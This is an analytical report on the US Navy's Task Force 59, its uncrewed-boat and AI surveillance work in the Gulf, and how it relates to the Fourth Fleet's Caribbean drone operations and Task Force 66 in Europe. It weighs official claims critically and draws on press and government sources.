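# How the US Navy's Task Force 59 influenced Task Force 66, Replicator and military AI adoption

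## What Task Force 59 did and what others could copy

The US Navy set up Task Force 59 in Bahrain in September 2021 to bring artificial intelligence and uncrewed boats, aircraft and submersibles into the daily work of its forces in the Middle East. Officials soon cited the unit as proof that the military could adopt such technology quickly. They have linked three later efforts to it: a drone campaign around Latin America, a unit called Task Force 66 in Europe and Africa, and Replicator, the Pentagon's plan, announced in August 2023, to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months.

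The Navy divides the seas among regional commands called numbered fleets. The Fourth Fleet covers Latin America and the Caribbean, the Fifth covers the Middle East, and the Sixth covers Europe and Africa. A task force is a unit within a fleet that has one kind of mission and its own commander. Its number starts with the fleet's number, so Task Force 59 belongs to the Fifth Fleet and Task Force 66 to the Sixth.

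The Fifth Fleet's waters, which include the Persian Gulf, the Red Sea and the Strait of Hormuz, cover about 2.5 million square miles, according to NAVCENT's release *Task Force 59 Launches New Unmanned Task Group 59.1* (2024). Officials acknowledge in ABC7 Los Angeles' *What to know about the unmanned drone boat* (2026) that the Navy has too few crewed ships to watch the whole area constantly. Task Force 59 was meant to improve what the Navy calls maritime domain awareness, which means knowing what vessels are in an area of sea and what they are doing.

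### Founding and method

Vice Adm. Brad Cooper, then commander of the Fifth Fleet, announced the task force on 8 September 2021 and commissioned it the next day under Capt. Michael Brasseur, a former captain of a littoral combat ship. Naval News' *U.S. Navy's New Task Force 59 Teams Manned with Unmanned Systems* reports that the design dated only from late July and that the fleet paid for the unit out of existing resources. Cooper told reporters that systems that worked in the Middle East would probably work elsewhere, and that the Navy would then spread them to other fleets. When they asked why he had not started in the Pacific, he cited the Middle East's maritime character and its large naval coalition, and added that Pacific monsoons might interfere. But if weather helped decide where to test, success in the Gulf is weaker evidence that the systems would work in other oceans.

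Task Force 59 began with products that companies already sold, which is very different from how the Navy usually buys. The Navy's two largest robotic vessel programmes fixed their requirements at the outset and then had long delays, according to *Robotic Autonomous Systems* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

Capt. Colin Corridan, who succeeded Brasseur in March 2023, described how the unit tests and adopts drones in Nextgov's *Navy's 2-year-old robot task force eyes more AI*. The unit brings a commercial drone to the region and runs it at sea beside the sailors who would use it. If the drone falls short, the unit adjusts it on the spot, often with the manufacturer's help. If it then performs well enough, it goes to the operators. The unit sets contract lengths so that it can drop drones that still fall short or are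 no longer useful.

Most of these contracts were contractor-owned, contractor-operated, meaning the company owns and runs the drone and the Navy pays for the data it collects. Sailors then need far less training, and the fleet avoids most of the logistics. Military Times (2022) reported that the Navy still controlled the missions of the unmanned surface vessels (USVs, boats with no crew aboard) it leased from industry. One supplier from the beginning was Saildrone, whose 23-foot Explorer sails by wind, runs its sensors on solar power and can stay out for months. Another, MARTAC, makes the Devil Ray T-38, a speedboat for rapid response.

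Cooper told Military Times that the unit tested, improved and retested these two craft in cycles of 60 to 90 days. It worked faster on a mesh network, which lets boats and ships relay one another's data where normal communications fail. The unit tried a rudimentary version at sea with Saudi Arabia, an improved one with Jordan a week later, another with Israel the week after that, and a fourth, by then using Starlink satellite links, with NATO allies off Portugal.

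*Unalone and Unafraid*, Patt and Clark's study for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, makes the general case for working in this order. It argues that the military should adapt its tactics to the drones it can get today, as manufacturers rearrange their workflow around available robots, instead of specifying an ideal machine and waiting for it.

Very little of Task Force 59's routine was specific to the Gulf. It had a staff of 30, with members from seven countries, when Corridan took over, according to NAVCENT's *Task Force 59 Welcomes New Commander during Ceremony in Jordan*. Another fleet could adopt the trials and contracts largely unchanged, but would find it harder to reproduce the nearby friendly navies and the launch sites at Manama in Bahrain and Aqaba in Jordan.

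### What the AI did

The AI only flagged unusual activity in sensor data. Cameras, radar and other sensors on the drones sent data to a control centre. Software compared it with the normal pattern of traffic and alerted an operator to anything that did not fit. People then decided whether to send a crewed ship to look. Cooper told Military Times in October 2022 that about 8,000 ships were under way in the Gulf, far too many for a person to spot the odd one out, and that AI could do it and was "pretty accurate". He gave no rate of false alarms or missed vessels, so his claim is hard to assess.

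A year later Corridan made the technology sound less finished, telling Nextgov that the unit was still working to get its AI to identify items of concern from the drones' sensors and raise an alert. The two men may have meant different things, since picking out a strange track among thousands is easier than recognising objects on camera. Corridan wanted one sailor to control up to 100 drones, but the number at the time was described only as "multiples". Neither he nor his successors seem to have published a later figure, so there is no public evidence of how far the ratio has moved. The ratio matters to anyone copying the unit, because drones that each need most of a sailor's attention do little to reduce the number of sailors needed.

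### The hours and the hundred boats

The task force's drones had logged just over 7,000 operating hours by March 2022 (Seapower, 2022), more than 30,000 by January 2023, when Cooper declared the unit fully operational (DefenseScoop, 2023), and 55,000 by October 2023. The October total covered about 15 types of drone, more than 30 exercises and six operational deployments. At the January conference where Cooper made his announcement, Adm. Mike Gilday, the Navy's top officer, said he wanted to move faster in scaling the work beyond the Fifth Fleet, according to Defense One's *As a Groundbreaking Unmanned Task Force Hits Stride* (2023). That April, with about a year and a half of experience to go on, the Navy named the Fourth Fleet as the next site.

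The total operating hours can also sound more impressive than they are. Spread over the 25 months since the task force was founded, 55,000 hours is an average of three boats at sea at any given moment. Activity was sometimes much higher, as in early 2022, when about 80 unmanned systems took part in one large exercise. Operating hours measure how much the drones were used, not how many smugglers the fleet caught because a drone was watching.

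Cooper had set a more demanding target. In March 2022 he said he wanted 100 USVs patrolling the region by the summer of 2023. The United States would supply 20, and its partners would supply the other 80 at their own expense. By October 2022 Bahrain and Kuwait had committed to buying some. On 21 February 2023 the Navy announced that the participating countries were nearing the halfway point, according to US Central Command (CENTCOM), which directs American forces in the Middle East. In October 2023, eight months later and after the deadline had passed, the fleet's spokesman, Cmdr. Rick Chernitzer, told a Bahraini newspaper in an interview republished by Zawya that they were "about halfway there" and expected to exceed the goal. The Navy does not appear to have announced since then that it reached 100. Most likely, it missed the deadline by a wide margin and dropped the target.

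### From experiments to operations

In January 2024 the task force created a smaller unit, Task Group 59.1, under Lt. Luis Echeverria. He said in Breaking Defense's *Navy's new Task Group 59.1 to usher unmanned systems into 'operational realm'* (2024) that Task Force 59 would keep bringing in and experimenting with new systems, while 59.1 would use proven ones in real operations alongside crewed ships. Britain and New Zealand joined as partners. Echeverria was also training sailors for what the Navy calls the hybrid fleet, in which crewed ships and unmanned systems work together.

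Stars and Stripes (2024) reported that the group had seven sailors, plus civilian contractors. Echeverria expected its drones to guide Navy SEALs to boats carrying drugs or weapons, and said the drones could also launch missiles. But more than two years after its founding, Task Force 59 was still not involved in the main naval fight in its region. The Houthi movement in Yemen was firing on merchant ships in the Red Sea, and the fleet's spokesman told the same newspaper that the task force had no part in defending them.

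One of the group's first jobs, sending a Lightfish, a small surface drone made by Seasats, into the Red Sea with untested deception equipment, went badly. Seck's *Inside the Navy task group testing drone boats in the Red Sea* quotes a speech in which Echeverria said "We failed" and called it a good failure because it came quickly. Later that year, with improvements and clearer operating procedures, the boat sailed 600 nautical miles over 17 days and worked with crewed ships. The method had worked as Corridan described. By spring 2025 the group was testing small boats that could work out their own position while an enemy jammed GPS.

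The unit worked on weapons, but the official accounts are imprecise. NAVCENT's 2024 release mentions live munitions from a Devil Ray that "hit every time", without giving the number of shots. NAVCENT's *Task Force 59 Holds Change of Command Ceremony* (2025) credits Capt. John Barrientos, who took command in July 2024, with the first remote launch of a loitering munition from an unmanned system. But a sailor in Bahrain had already fired Switchblades, which are loitering munitions, from an unmanned speedboat during an exercise in autumn 2023. The Navy may define the two events differently. The 2025 release is more specific about the Flexrotor, a small drone aircraft that flew more than 600 hours in 94 sorties from six Navy ships.

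### How strong a proof

The best evidence for Task Force 59 comes from waters where its boats were at risk of seizure. In 2022 Iranian forces twice tried to seize Saildrones. In one case an Iranian support ship was towing an Explorer before American naval forces intervened and detached the line. Theft attempts increased after the Hamas attack on Israel in October 2023, Echeverria said, but the Navy kept every boat. Bryan Clark, the Hudson Institute analyst who wrote *Unalone and Unafraid* with Dan Patt, told Nextgov that the unit's biggest success was showing that commercial USVs, not just drones built for the Navy, could do military surveillance in a place as difficult as the Persian Gulf.

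Cooper liked to say that partners could put unmanned boats to sea "for pennies on the dollar", but that figure leaves out the expensive ships that have to be within reach in contested water. An unarmed boat with nobody aboard can do little to stop another vessel from towing it away, and in the 2022 towing incident crewed forces had to recover the boat.

Clark's objection was to the contracts. He told Nextgov that the Fifth Fleet itself had recognized that the Navy would probably have to own the drones to use the model for military missions. He did not explain why, but a company's employees can sell pictures of passing ships far more comfortably than they can operate a weapon. If he was right, the part of Task Force 59 that was easiest to copy was suited to watching smugglers and fishing boats, and a fleet preparing for war would have to buy its own drones and train its own crews. Clark expected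 this to matter most in the Pacific, where he thought the Navy would want drones more for targeting and attack than for surveillance. He wished the Navy had gone there next and skipped the Fourth Fleet.

He also hoped regional partners would take over surveillance while the Navy adapted drones for combat. Some of that has happened. By April 2025 the Combined Maritime Forces (2025), a multinational naval coalition based in Bahrain, was using uncrewed vessels to watch the Red Sea. More broadly, Clark told Fabey in *Analysis indicates US Navy should shift from teaming manned and unmanned force* that Task Force 59 and similar experiments mostly used drones as helpers for crewed units, which he thinks wastes the strengths of both.

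Almost everything known about the unit's results comes from the Navy, its suppliers or interviews with its officers. No independent study of what Task Force 59 cost or achieved seems to be public. In one commentary, *What NAVCENT's Task Force 59 needs to be a true success* (2023), Alsaied and Saab admired the unit but thought it needed more work to reach its potential. The nearest thing to an audit is GAO's work on the Navy as a whole. Its 2026 summary, which does not name Task Force 59, found that experiments with robotic systems were helping the Navy to refine its concepts and requirements, but that over several decades the Navy had had limited success in turning such efforts into acquisition programmes. According to the notes to GAO's *Uncrewed Maritime Systems* (2022), as of September 2024 the Navy had no metrics for the collective performance of its uncrewed systems and no full estimate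 of their cost. Without those measures, the Navy could not say with much confidence whether Task Force 59 was worth imitating.

### The rescue of June 2026

Task Force 59's best-known operation was a rescue at sea in June 2026, after an April ceasefire in the war between the United States and Iran. The unit had begun fielding the Corsair, a 24-foot USV built by the Texas company Saronic, in late March, shortly before the ceasefire. Early on 9 June, local time, an Army Apache helicopter went down off Oman, near the Strait of Hormuz. A Corsair found the two crew members in the water, and they climbed aboard. It carried them to another spot at sea, where a helicopter hoisted them up. Central Command said the rescue took about two hours, and officials described it as the first of its kind by an unmanned surface vessel.

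Commanders chose the drone to rescue the two Apache crew members because it was close and capable, a Central Command spokesman said, according to MarineLink's *US Navy Drone Rescues Apache Helicopter Crew* (2026). Its proximity means that Task Force 59 already had a working boat in dangerous water about ten weeks after the type arrived, and commanders trusted it with two lives. In 2023, such a rescue would have been a demonstration in an exercise.

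One successful rescue isn't enough to estimate a success rate, though. The soldiers were fit enough to climb aboard without help, and a crewed helicopter completed the rescue. Public accounts don't make clear how much of the search was done by the boat's software and how much by a remote operator, or whether a helicopter alone would have been slower. The rescue also provides no evidence about the AI that flags suspicious ships.

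A month later, Central Command used three Corsairs to strike the Iranian naval base at Bandar Abbas, the first American use of sea drones in combat, according to Barrett's *Sea drones strike Iranian port in combat first for US* (2026). Seapower's *CENTCOM Launches First-Ever Multinational Attack Drone Task Force* (2026) reports that Task Force 59 had also flown a one-way attack drone from a Navy ship in December 2025. AGSI's *Emerging Technologies and U.S. Military Power in the Gulf* says it "remains to be seen" whether such uses become routine.

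The Navy bought the Corsair instead of using the contractor-owned model. The same AGSI analysis traces the boat to a $392 million Navy production contract in late 2025, and DefenseScoop quoted a speaker who said the Navy had four small USVs early in 2025 and close to 400 by the end of that year. Clark's prediction about ownership has held up well so far, because the Navy bought the boats when the work turned to war.

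## The Fourth Fleet's drone campaign

The Navy based its next drone effort on Task Force 59. On 4 April 2023, Navy Secretary Carlos Del Toro announced that the Fourth Fleet would use unmanned systems in its operations around Latin America. According to the U.S. Navy transcript, he said the fleet's waters were the best place to "operationalize the concepts" that Task Force 59 had developed. The drones would look for smugglers and illegal fishing, including by Chinese fleets.

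People also moved from one effort to the other. Engineers from a Navy technical centre spent nearly two years supporting Task Force 59 in Bahrain before they joined the Fourth Fleet's exercises in July and October 2023, according to *NIWC Atlantic Engages Navy Leaders, Supports Hybrid Fleet Exercise in Key West* (Ghiringhelli, 2023). The Fifth Fleet sent an adviser to the July exercise. Adm. Mike Gilday said the Navy would also use what it had learned in the Middle East about controlling drones over mesh networks. But the Fourth Fleet also had experience of its own. Its commander, Rear Adm. Jim Aiken, said it had been experimenting with unmanned technology since 2008.

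### A staff office instead of a task force

The original plan was to set up a Task Force 49 for the Fourth Fleet's drones, the fleet's technology director, Cmdr. David Edwards, said in Breaking Defense's *With UNITAS, Navy expands operational unmanned tech to 4th Fleet in SOUTHCOM* (2023). Gilday had ruled that out by the time of Del Toro's announcement. According to Defense One's *Navy Expands Unmanned Operations to 4th Fleet* (2023), he saw the drones as just additional sensors and wanted to "normalize them" by having the existing staff handle them as part of "intelligence, operations, plans, manpower".

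As a compromise, the fleet created a new staff office, the N9, to decide which unmanned systems would be useful and to work them into its planning. This gave the specialists a place on the staff, but not a separate force with its own commander.

A separate task force can move faster because its commander has one job and can start trials without persuading the rest of the staff. This helps explain how Task Force 59 went from design to commissioning in weeks. But the officers who plan the fleet's patrols may come to see drones as somebody else's project. Running drones from within the fleet staff addresses that problem, because the people who direct crewed ships also have to use the drones' data. Edwards said of the July exercise that the drones weren't "a side experiment". However, the staff then has to divide its attention between drones and its other work, and no commander's success depends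 on drones alone.

The Navy doesn't seem to have published any comparison of the two designs, but later commanders have leaned towards separate units. The Sixth Fleet went back to a task force in 2024. In April 2026 Gen. Francis Donovan, the head of Southern Command, which oversees the Fourth Fleet, launched a separate command for air, surface and underwater drones, according to DefenseScoop's *Southcom creates new Autonomous Warfare Command to build up its drone prowess* (2026). Donovan's command covers far more than the Navy's boats, so its creation doesn't prove that the staff model failed.

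### From UNITAS to Windward Stack

The campaign started at UNITAS, an annual multinational exercise that Colombia hosted in July 2023. The exercise involved 26 warships and about 7,000 people from 20 countries, according to DVIDS's *UNITAS LXIV Concludes in Colombia* (2023). The drones included a small surveillance aircraft, a Wave Glider surface vessel and a Kingfish underwater vehicle. Aiken said that when the navies sank a ship for target practice, drones helped check that the area was clear, identify the target and assess the damage.

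The exercise lasted less than two weeks, which was too short to learn how drones would fit into daily work. Operation Windward Stack was meant to run for many months. In September 2023, commercial operators began launching ten Saildrone Voyagers from Key West, Florida (U.S. 4th Fleet, 2023). The Voyager is a 33-foot boat similar to the Explorer that Task Force 59 used, and Saildrone supplied it under the same contractor-owned, contractor-operated arrangement. The boats sailed to the Windward Passage, between Cuba and Haiti, and sent data on what they detected to the fleet's command centre.

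Almost all the published results come from Saildrone, which reports that the ten boats sailed more than 130,000 nautical miles over 2,700 combined days at sea and detected 116,000 "unique contacts", or 43 per boat per day. About 98,000 of them were not broadcasting on AIS, the radio system that ships use to report their identity and position. Saildrone calls these "dark targets", but a missing signal isn't necessarily suspicious. International rules require AIS on large ships, while many small fishing boats and yachts don't have to carry it. Saildrone doesn't say how many of the contacts were smugglers, or how many led a ship or aircraft to investigate.

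The company also cites the Center for Naval Analyses, a research organisation that works for the Navy, which estimated the cost at $4.25 per square nautical mile per day over an area of 12,500 square nautical miles. If the ten boats covered that area together, they cost about $53,000 a day. That may well be cheap compared with a warship, but the area is less than 2 percent of the Caribbean, and a Saildrone can't stop a boat it finds.

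Burgess reports in *Benign 4th Fleet AOR Useful for Unmanned Vehicle Operationalization, Admiral Says* that Aiken said Saildrones north of Haiti had an unexpected benefit, which was to deter migrants from setting out. The manufacturer, Saildrone, goes further and credits its fleet with reducing departures. Neither gives figures for departures before and after the boats arrived, and many other things affect whether people leave Haiti, so the claim is plausible but unproven.

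### The Key West trials

While Windward Stack was starting, the fleet tried to find out how well a Saildrone detects suspected drug runners. On 29 September 2023, Saildrone and Joint Interagency Task Force South, the Key West body that coordinates the tracking of smugglers, tested a Voyager's radar and electronic sensors against targets at sea. They wanted to know how many Saildrones would give the best chance of detection in a given area. U.S. 4th Fleet's *C4F's Hybrid Fleet Completes Target Detection Test* (2023) calls the test successful but gives neither a detection rate nor the number of Saildrones required, the two figures another fleet would most need to copy the operation.

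The fleet also held larger trials at Key West each year. The October 2023 event drew 305 participants and 18 industry partners, according to U.S. 4th Fleet's *Hybrid Fleet Campaign Event Evaluates Technology For Future Operations* (2023). Although the fleet's daily work was surveillance, it was already using the event to study combat, including how drones could survive, keep operating at sea and contribute to a "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it.

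The September 2024 event involved 31 industry partners and tested kill chains made up of attritable drones, which are cheap enough that commanders can accept losing them. Edwards said the experiments were "not about reaching 100% of our objectives". Bad weather disrupted the end of the event, but U.S. 4th Fleet's *2024 Hybrid Fleet Campaign Event Tests Technology for Future Operations* (2024) reports that crews met every predetermined objective. It doesn't list the objectives or say which systems did badly, so an outsider can't learn much from the result.

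By April 2026 the event included live attacks. Drones, helicopters and a littoral combat ship found and tracked a captured drug boat, and the forces destroyed several such boats, according to a Navy release by Archer (2026). Archer doesn't say whether a drone fired any of the weapons. He writes that the exercise proved the concept's "real-world effectiveness", but the targets were staged, and real smugglers try hard to avoid detection.

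### Southern Spear

In January 2025 the fleet announced Operation Southern Spear as the successor to Windward Stack. U.S. 4th Fleet's *Operation Southern Spear* (2025) stated that the aim was to move from "short-duration experimentation into long-duration operations". Drones would work with Coast Guard cutters and send data to operations centres ashore. Shephard Media's *US Navy seeks the best combinations of crewed vessels* reported that the operation would last through the summer of 2025.

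Saildrone doubled its contribution to 20 Voyagers, each under contract for 180 days. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, arranged the contract. Saildrone's chief executive, Richard Jenkins, said in Breaking Defense's *Navy's 4th Fleet to start operation focused on unmanned systems* that the Navy "literally doesn't have the eyeballs" to take in everything the boats collect. The company therefore had to filter the data before passing it on. Task Force 59 had wanted AI to solve this same problem, and adding boats made it worse.

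The mix of drones grew much more slowly than planned. In October 2023 the fleet said that fast interceptor boats and drone aircraft would join the Saildrones "in the coming months". It promised both again for Southern Spear, and in June 2026 it listed them, along with high-altitude balloons, as additions for that year. Some may have taken part for short periods, but Saildrone says that its Voyager, a surveillance boat, is the only USV to have worked with the fleet continuously since 2023. The lasting operation therefore seems to have consisted mostly of one company's boats.

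### Two operations with one name

On 13 November 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced another Operation Southern Spear, the military campaign against boats that the Trump administration accuses of carrying drugs. The campaign's deadly strikes had begun in early September. A Pentagon official told DefenseScoop that the announcement was "a formal operation naming" for what forces in the region were already doing (*Hegseth announces Operation Southern Spear after 20th US strike against alleged 'narco-terrorists'*, 2025). By 22 June 2026 the government had disclosed 66 strikes that killed at least 196 people, according to *US Navy, Saildrone to use unmanned systems in expanded counternarcotics role* (Barrett, 2026).

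The shared name has caused confusion. NewsNation's *Hegseth announces 'Operation Southern Spear' to quash 'narco-terrorists'* said it was unclear how the new announcement related to January's. The Miami Herald described Hegseth's campaign as a step in the Navy's drone programme, probably because it had mixed up the two.

The Navy's and Saildrone's accounts of the boats' work describe surveillance and one drug seizure, and don't link the Fourth Fleet's drones to the strikes. Barrett covers the Saildrone contract and the strikes in the same article but doesn't say that the boats found targets for attack. A connection is possible because the drones were monitoring some of the same seas in the same months, but the shared name isn't evidence of one.

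### The October 2025 seizure

A cocaine seizure is the best evidence that the campaign produced more than data. *Navy's unmanned vessels key to $81 million cocaine seizure in Caribbean* (Williams, 2026) reports that on 16 October 2025 an unmanned vessel detected and tracked a boat, and a Navy ship then intercepted it and seized cocaine worth $81 million. Williams doesn't name the manufacturer, but Saildrone (2026) says the vessel was one of its Voyagers.

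Williams calls the boat "a target of interest designated by Joint Interagency Task Force South". This suggests that other intelligence had already pointed to it, and that the drone's role was to find it at sea and track it until a ship arrived. That work is useful and would otherwise have tied up a crewed ship or aircraft, but it is much easier than picking an unknown smuggler out of thousands of ordinary boats.

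This is only one seizure, and it came more than two years after the first Saildrones left Key West. The Navy may have made others that it didn't publicise. Without a count of seizures, or of drone alerts that didn't lead to one, it's impossible to tell how much the boats improved the fleet's chances of making a seizure.

The Navy was satisfied enough to pay for more. In August 2026 Saildrone announced a $16.3 million task order to keep its Voyagers working in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific. The company didn't say how many boats the order covers or for how long. At the apparent Windward Stack rate, it would keep ten boats at sea for about ten months.

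### Should the Navy have gone to the Pacific?

In *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called the work in the Middle East and Latin America "great examples" of applying new technology. He separately urged Gilday's successor to fund such efforts reliably. Still, Del Toro and Gilday presented the Latin American work partly as preparation for countering China, which raises the question of why the Navy didn't go straight to the Pacific.

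Gilday told reporters that the Navy wasn't ready to send large numbers of drones to the Indo-Pacific because it still had "a lot to learn" in a "relatively benign environment", according to Defense One's *The Navy Wants Drones to Counter China's Gray-Zone Moves* (2023). The Fourth Fleet also had real missions for the drones and, in his view, too few ships to watch the approaches to North America. Aiken said the fleet could take risks in its region. One drone, which he didn't name, performed badly in high seas, and leasing made it easier to drop such systems.

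This is a good argument for learning how to keep boats at sea for months and handle their data, which the Navy would need to do in the Pacific, but a weak one for learning how drones survive against an enemy. Task Force 59 had already faced Iranian attempts to seize its boats, so Latin America was an easier test in that respect. CSIS's *Autonomy and Affordable Mass in Latin America and the Caribbean* supports testing there but notes that criminal groups have nothing like the jamming and air defences that American forces have met around the Strait of Hormuz.

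The Navy was also running experiments in the Pacific. Clark complained to Janes that the Navy mostly used drones to support crewed units, and he included the Pacific experiments in that criticism. The Fourth Fleet's contribution to the Pacific is harder to identify. In its accounts of Windward Stack and Southern Spear, the fleet promised lessons for other forces but didn't name a tactic or system that another fleet later adopted.

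## Task Force 66 in Europe and Africa

The Sixth Fleet gave its drones to a separate task force, as the Fifth Fleet had done, whereas the Fourth Fleet left them to its existing staff. The Sixth Fleet announced Task Force 66 on 21 May 2024, with Rear Adm. Michael Mattis in command and a planned staff of 40 in Naples. In the official release, Edy (2024) calls it the Navy's first "all-domain" task force, meaning it combines work at sea, on land, and in the air, space, cyberspace and the information field.

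Some accounts date the unit to 2023, when planning began. Mattis (2025), in *2025 Summer Quarter Graduation Remarks*, recalled getting his instructions in May 2023 from Adm. Stuart Munsch, who commanded the Navy's forces in Europe and Africa. By late that summer, Mattis was working to set up the unit, which took over from Task Force Poseidon, a group already helping Ukraine. Task Force 66 was also operating slightly before its announcement, since Edy reports that it had recently joined drone tests aboard an American ship off Gabon. Later Navy releases give May 2024 as the founding date.

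### Did it copy Task Force 59?

Task Force 59 and Task Force 66 both try out commercial drone boats, but their similar names are little evidence that one copied the other. The Sixth Fleet already had several task forces, including one for missile defence whose mission dates from 2016, according to U.S. 6th Fleet's *CTF-64*.

Edy's announcement doesn't mention Task Force 59. It names as partners the Disruptive Capabilities Office (DCO), which tries to get new technology to the fleets quickly, and the Naval Innovation Center at the Naval Postgraduate School. Mattis's slides for a talk in England that day, *U.S. Navy Standing Up All-Domain Task Force in Europe/Africa* (Mattis, 2024), don't mention Task Force 59 either. They describe what the Army's Multi-Domain Task Force and the new Navy unit do on consecutive slides. They also quote Jeff Kline, a retired Navy captain, on "sea denial", which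 means using many small, armed vessels and drones to keep an enemy out of an area. In his graduation speech, Mattis said the "whole point" of the unit was that the Navy had been doing too little to help Ukraine at sea.

Mattis must have known about Task Force 59, so he may have drawn on it even though he left it out. The DCO was the most likely route for its ideas, but that office descends mainly from the Unmanned Task Force, a small group that the Navy also created in 2021 and whose work was largely classified. Fleet commanders gave the group their hardest problems, and it looked for existing technology that might solve them. Its head, Michael Stewart, could ask the Navy's second-ranking officer for small sums to test an idea without going through the usual budget process, according to Defense News (2023). Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the DCO took over the group's methods and key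 staff. Navy Secretary Carlos Del Toro wanted the fleets, including the Fifth with its Task Force 59, to share their lessons through the new office.

Jay Faylo, a DCO official, came closest to acknowledging a debt to Task Force 59. His slides, *The Power of Disruption* (Faylo, 2024), prepared for the conference where Mattis spoke, list the task force with drones, commercial space and Starlink as examples of disruption. By June 2025 Faylo was in charge of unmanned systems at Task Force 66. *"Low-cost. Attritable. No Regrets." At Combined Naval Event 2025* (Eisenberg, 2025) reports that Capt. Colin Corridan, who had led Task Force 59, was by then the DCO's acting director and had appeared on a panel with Mattis. These contacts make some influence likely, but Corridan was still in Bahrain when Mattis planned Task Force 66. The evidence suggests that the unit was designed around Ukraine and later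 picked up people and ideas from the same small circle as Task Force 59.

### How the two units differ

Cooper put maritime domain awareness first among Task Force 59's purposes, Defense Daily reported. Task Force 66 had a broader mission from the start, which included scouting for long-range weapons and hiding friendly forces from enemy scouts, according to Mattis's slides. The unit also trained Ukrainian forces and handled delivery of their equipment, while a sister unit, Task Force 166, sought resources for Ukraine and shared intelligence with it. But much of what Task Force 66 has done with its own boats is surveillance, so the two units' operations at sea are more alike than their stated missions.

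Both task forces planned for partners to do much of the work. Cooper wanted Gulf states and other partners to supply 80 of his 100 boats. Mattis said his instructions were to speed up NATO allies' use of drones until they could take over the job, but added that he had updated the wording to reflect newer thinking. NATO members buy their own systems, so he stresses common technical standards in his slides. In Africa, the Navy brings the boats, and local navies provide ports, ships and knowledge of their waters.

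The two task forces differ more clearly in who owns the drones. Task Force 59 mostly paid companies to run their own. Task Force 66's main boat is the Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC), a small, fast boat that the Navy was buying through Replicator, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy uses European exercise to help evaluate unmanned vessels* (2025). In 2026 the unit's GARCs came from a new Navy division whose sailors operate and maintain them. Some of these sailors are robotics warfare specialists, a new Navy job that Keenan describes in *USVDIV-32 Advances Unmanned Operations With NATO During BALTOPS 2026* (2026).

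Owning the boats brings back the training and maintenance that Task Force 59 had avoided through its contracts. In Seapower's *Task Force 66 Applies Lessons Learned From Black Sea Battle Lab* (2025), Faylo said that "'unmanned' isn't completely unmanned" and that keeping the systems working takes a lot of people. Public accounts don't make clear who owns the unit's other boats.

The Navy intended Task Force 66 to support combat, but its June 2025 release mentioned "lethal effects" only as a future possibility, "if necessary". The US first used armed surface drones in combat in the Middle East, in a July 2026 strike on what *U.S. Employs Armed Surface Drones In Combat For The First Time* (D'Urso, 2026) describes as a submarine and ship maintenance facility at Bandar Abbas. *CENTCOM launches multinational attack drone task force* (Stassis, 2026) reports that Central Command created a separate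 unit for attack drones, Task Force Falcon Strike, the next month. War with Iran is probably a better explanation for the Middle East's lead than the design of either task force.

### The Black Sea Battle Lab

Mattis's staff call the naval war between Ukraine and Russia the "Black Sea Battle Lab". They help Ukraine, watch what works and pass the lessons to the rest of the Navy. Mattis considers the lab better than an exercise because the enemy adapts and the jamming is real.

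In his graduation speech, he gave figures for how Ukraine's attacks improved. Between July and September 2023, Ukraine typically sent four to six USVs against Russian ships trying to blockade Odesa. About half broke down or had autonomy problems, leaving two or three to attack, and roughly every second attempt hit a ship. Ukraine hit ships four times but sank none. It then sent 10 to 12 boats at a time and sank three ships between January and March 2024. In each sinking, four to six boats hit the ship, and one went into a hole that another had made.

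In Mattis's figures, the attacks in 2024 were twice as large as those in 2023, and each boat was roughly four times as likely to hit. The real improvement was probably smaller, because the 2024 figures cover only the three sinkings, while the 2023 figures include attacks that missed. Larger attacks may have helped because a ship's crew can shoot at only so many boats at once, but better boats or tactics may also account for part of the improvement.

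Ukraine's advantage didn't last. Russia sent out helicopters and fighter jets to hunt Ukraine's USVs, and Mattis estimated that by July 2024 survival at sea had become about ten times harder for them. Ukraine responded by arming USVs with anti-aircraft missiles, which shot down helicopters and, in May 2025, a fighter. Mattis concluded that no weapon or tactic stays effective for long, so a navy has to keep changing both. He also said drones "alone cannot win the day" and need support from deception, missiles and other weapons.

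These lessons may not apply in all waters. Mattis told Stars and Stripes (2025) that they suit the Baltic, the eastern Mediterranean and the island waters near Japan, Taiwan and the northern Philippines. In the open Atlantic or Pacific, he said, a navy would need too many drones for the approach to be efficient.

### BALTOPS, June 2025

Task Force 66 applied the lessons at BALTOPS, an annual NATO exercise in the Baltic. This was the task force's first test at scale, with nearly two dozen systems, according to Defense Daily's *Navy Used BALTOPS Exercise To Demonstrate USV Tactics, Evaluating Vessels*. GARCs stood in for Ukraine's attack boats and made mock runs at the Sixth Fleet's flagship, USS Mount Whitney, and the destroyer USS Paul Ignatius, whose crews practised defending against them. The Navy was therefore using Ukraine's tactics first to learn how its own ships might survive them.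 The Navy hasn't published how many boats got through.

The exercise also tested products, much as those in Bahrain had. Mattis told Breaking Defense that the unit used at least ten GARCs, ten Rampages made by HavocAI and two Lightfish. The Rampages practised carrying supplies to troops ashore. He decided not to adopt them in their current form but was considering later versions. He described the Lightfish as operational but wanted more trials before trusting it on longer missions. The most the unit had controlled from one station at the same time was about 12 USVs and one drone aircraft. That figure is more precise than the "multiples" reported for Task Force 59 in 2023, but he didn't say how many people it took or how closely they had to supervise the boats.

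### The "deconstructed DDG"

Mattis calls his larger idea the "deconstructed DDG", after the Navy's abbreviation for a guided-missile destroyer. In Defense One's *How many drones does it take to replace a destroyer?* (2025), he said that 20 USVs of different types could take over a destroyer's mission at about one-thirtieth of the cost.

The thesis covers one mission at a time. Mattis's example was maritime domain awareness, which a destroyer does with its own sensors and crew. His flotilla would divide that work among USVs, and perhaps aerial and underwater drones, then combine their data over a network. In the Gulf of Guinea, for example, some boats could stay at sea for six months while others rotated in and out of port.

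Even if half the boats failed, as half of Ukraine's did in 2023, the 40 boats the Navy would need to keep 20 working would cost only a fifteenth as much as a destroyer. However, a long patrol tests boats differently from a short raid, and Mattis acknowledged that the Navy had no framework for working out how to rotate them.

Mattis's comparison is weak because the Navy would still need a destroyer for its other jobs. Having 20 boats take over its surveillance would free some of the ship's time, which could be very valuable if it is needed elsewhere, but wouldn't save the price of a ship. A fair comparison would use the cost of the days the destroyer would have spent on surveillance. Mattis also didn't specify whether his one-thirtieth figure included the people, ports and satellite links that the boats depend on.

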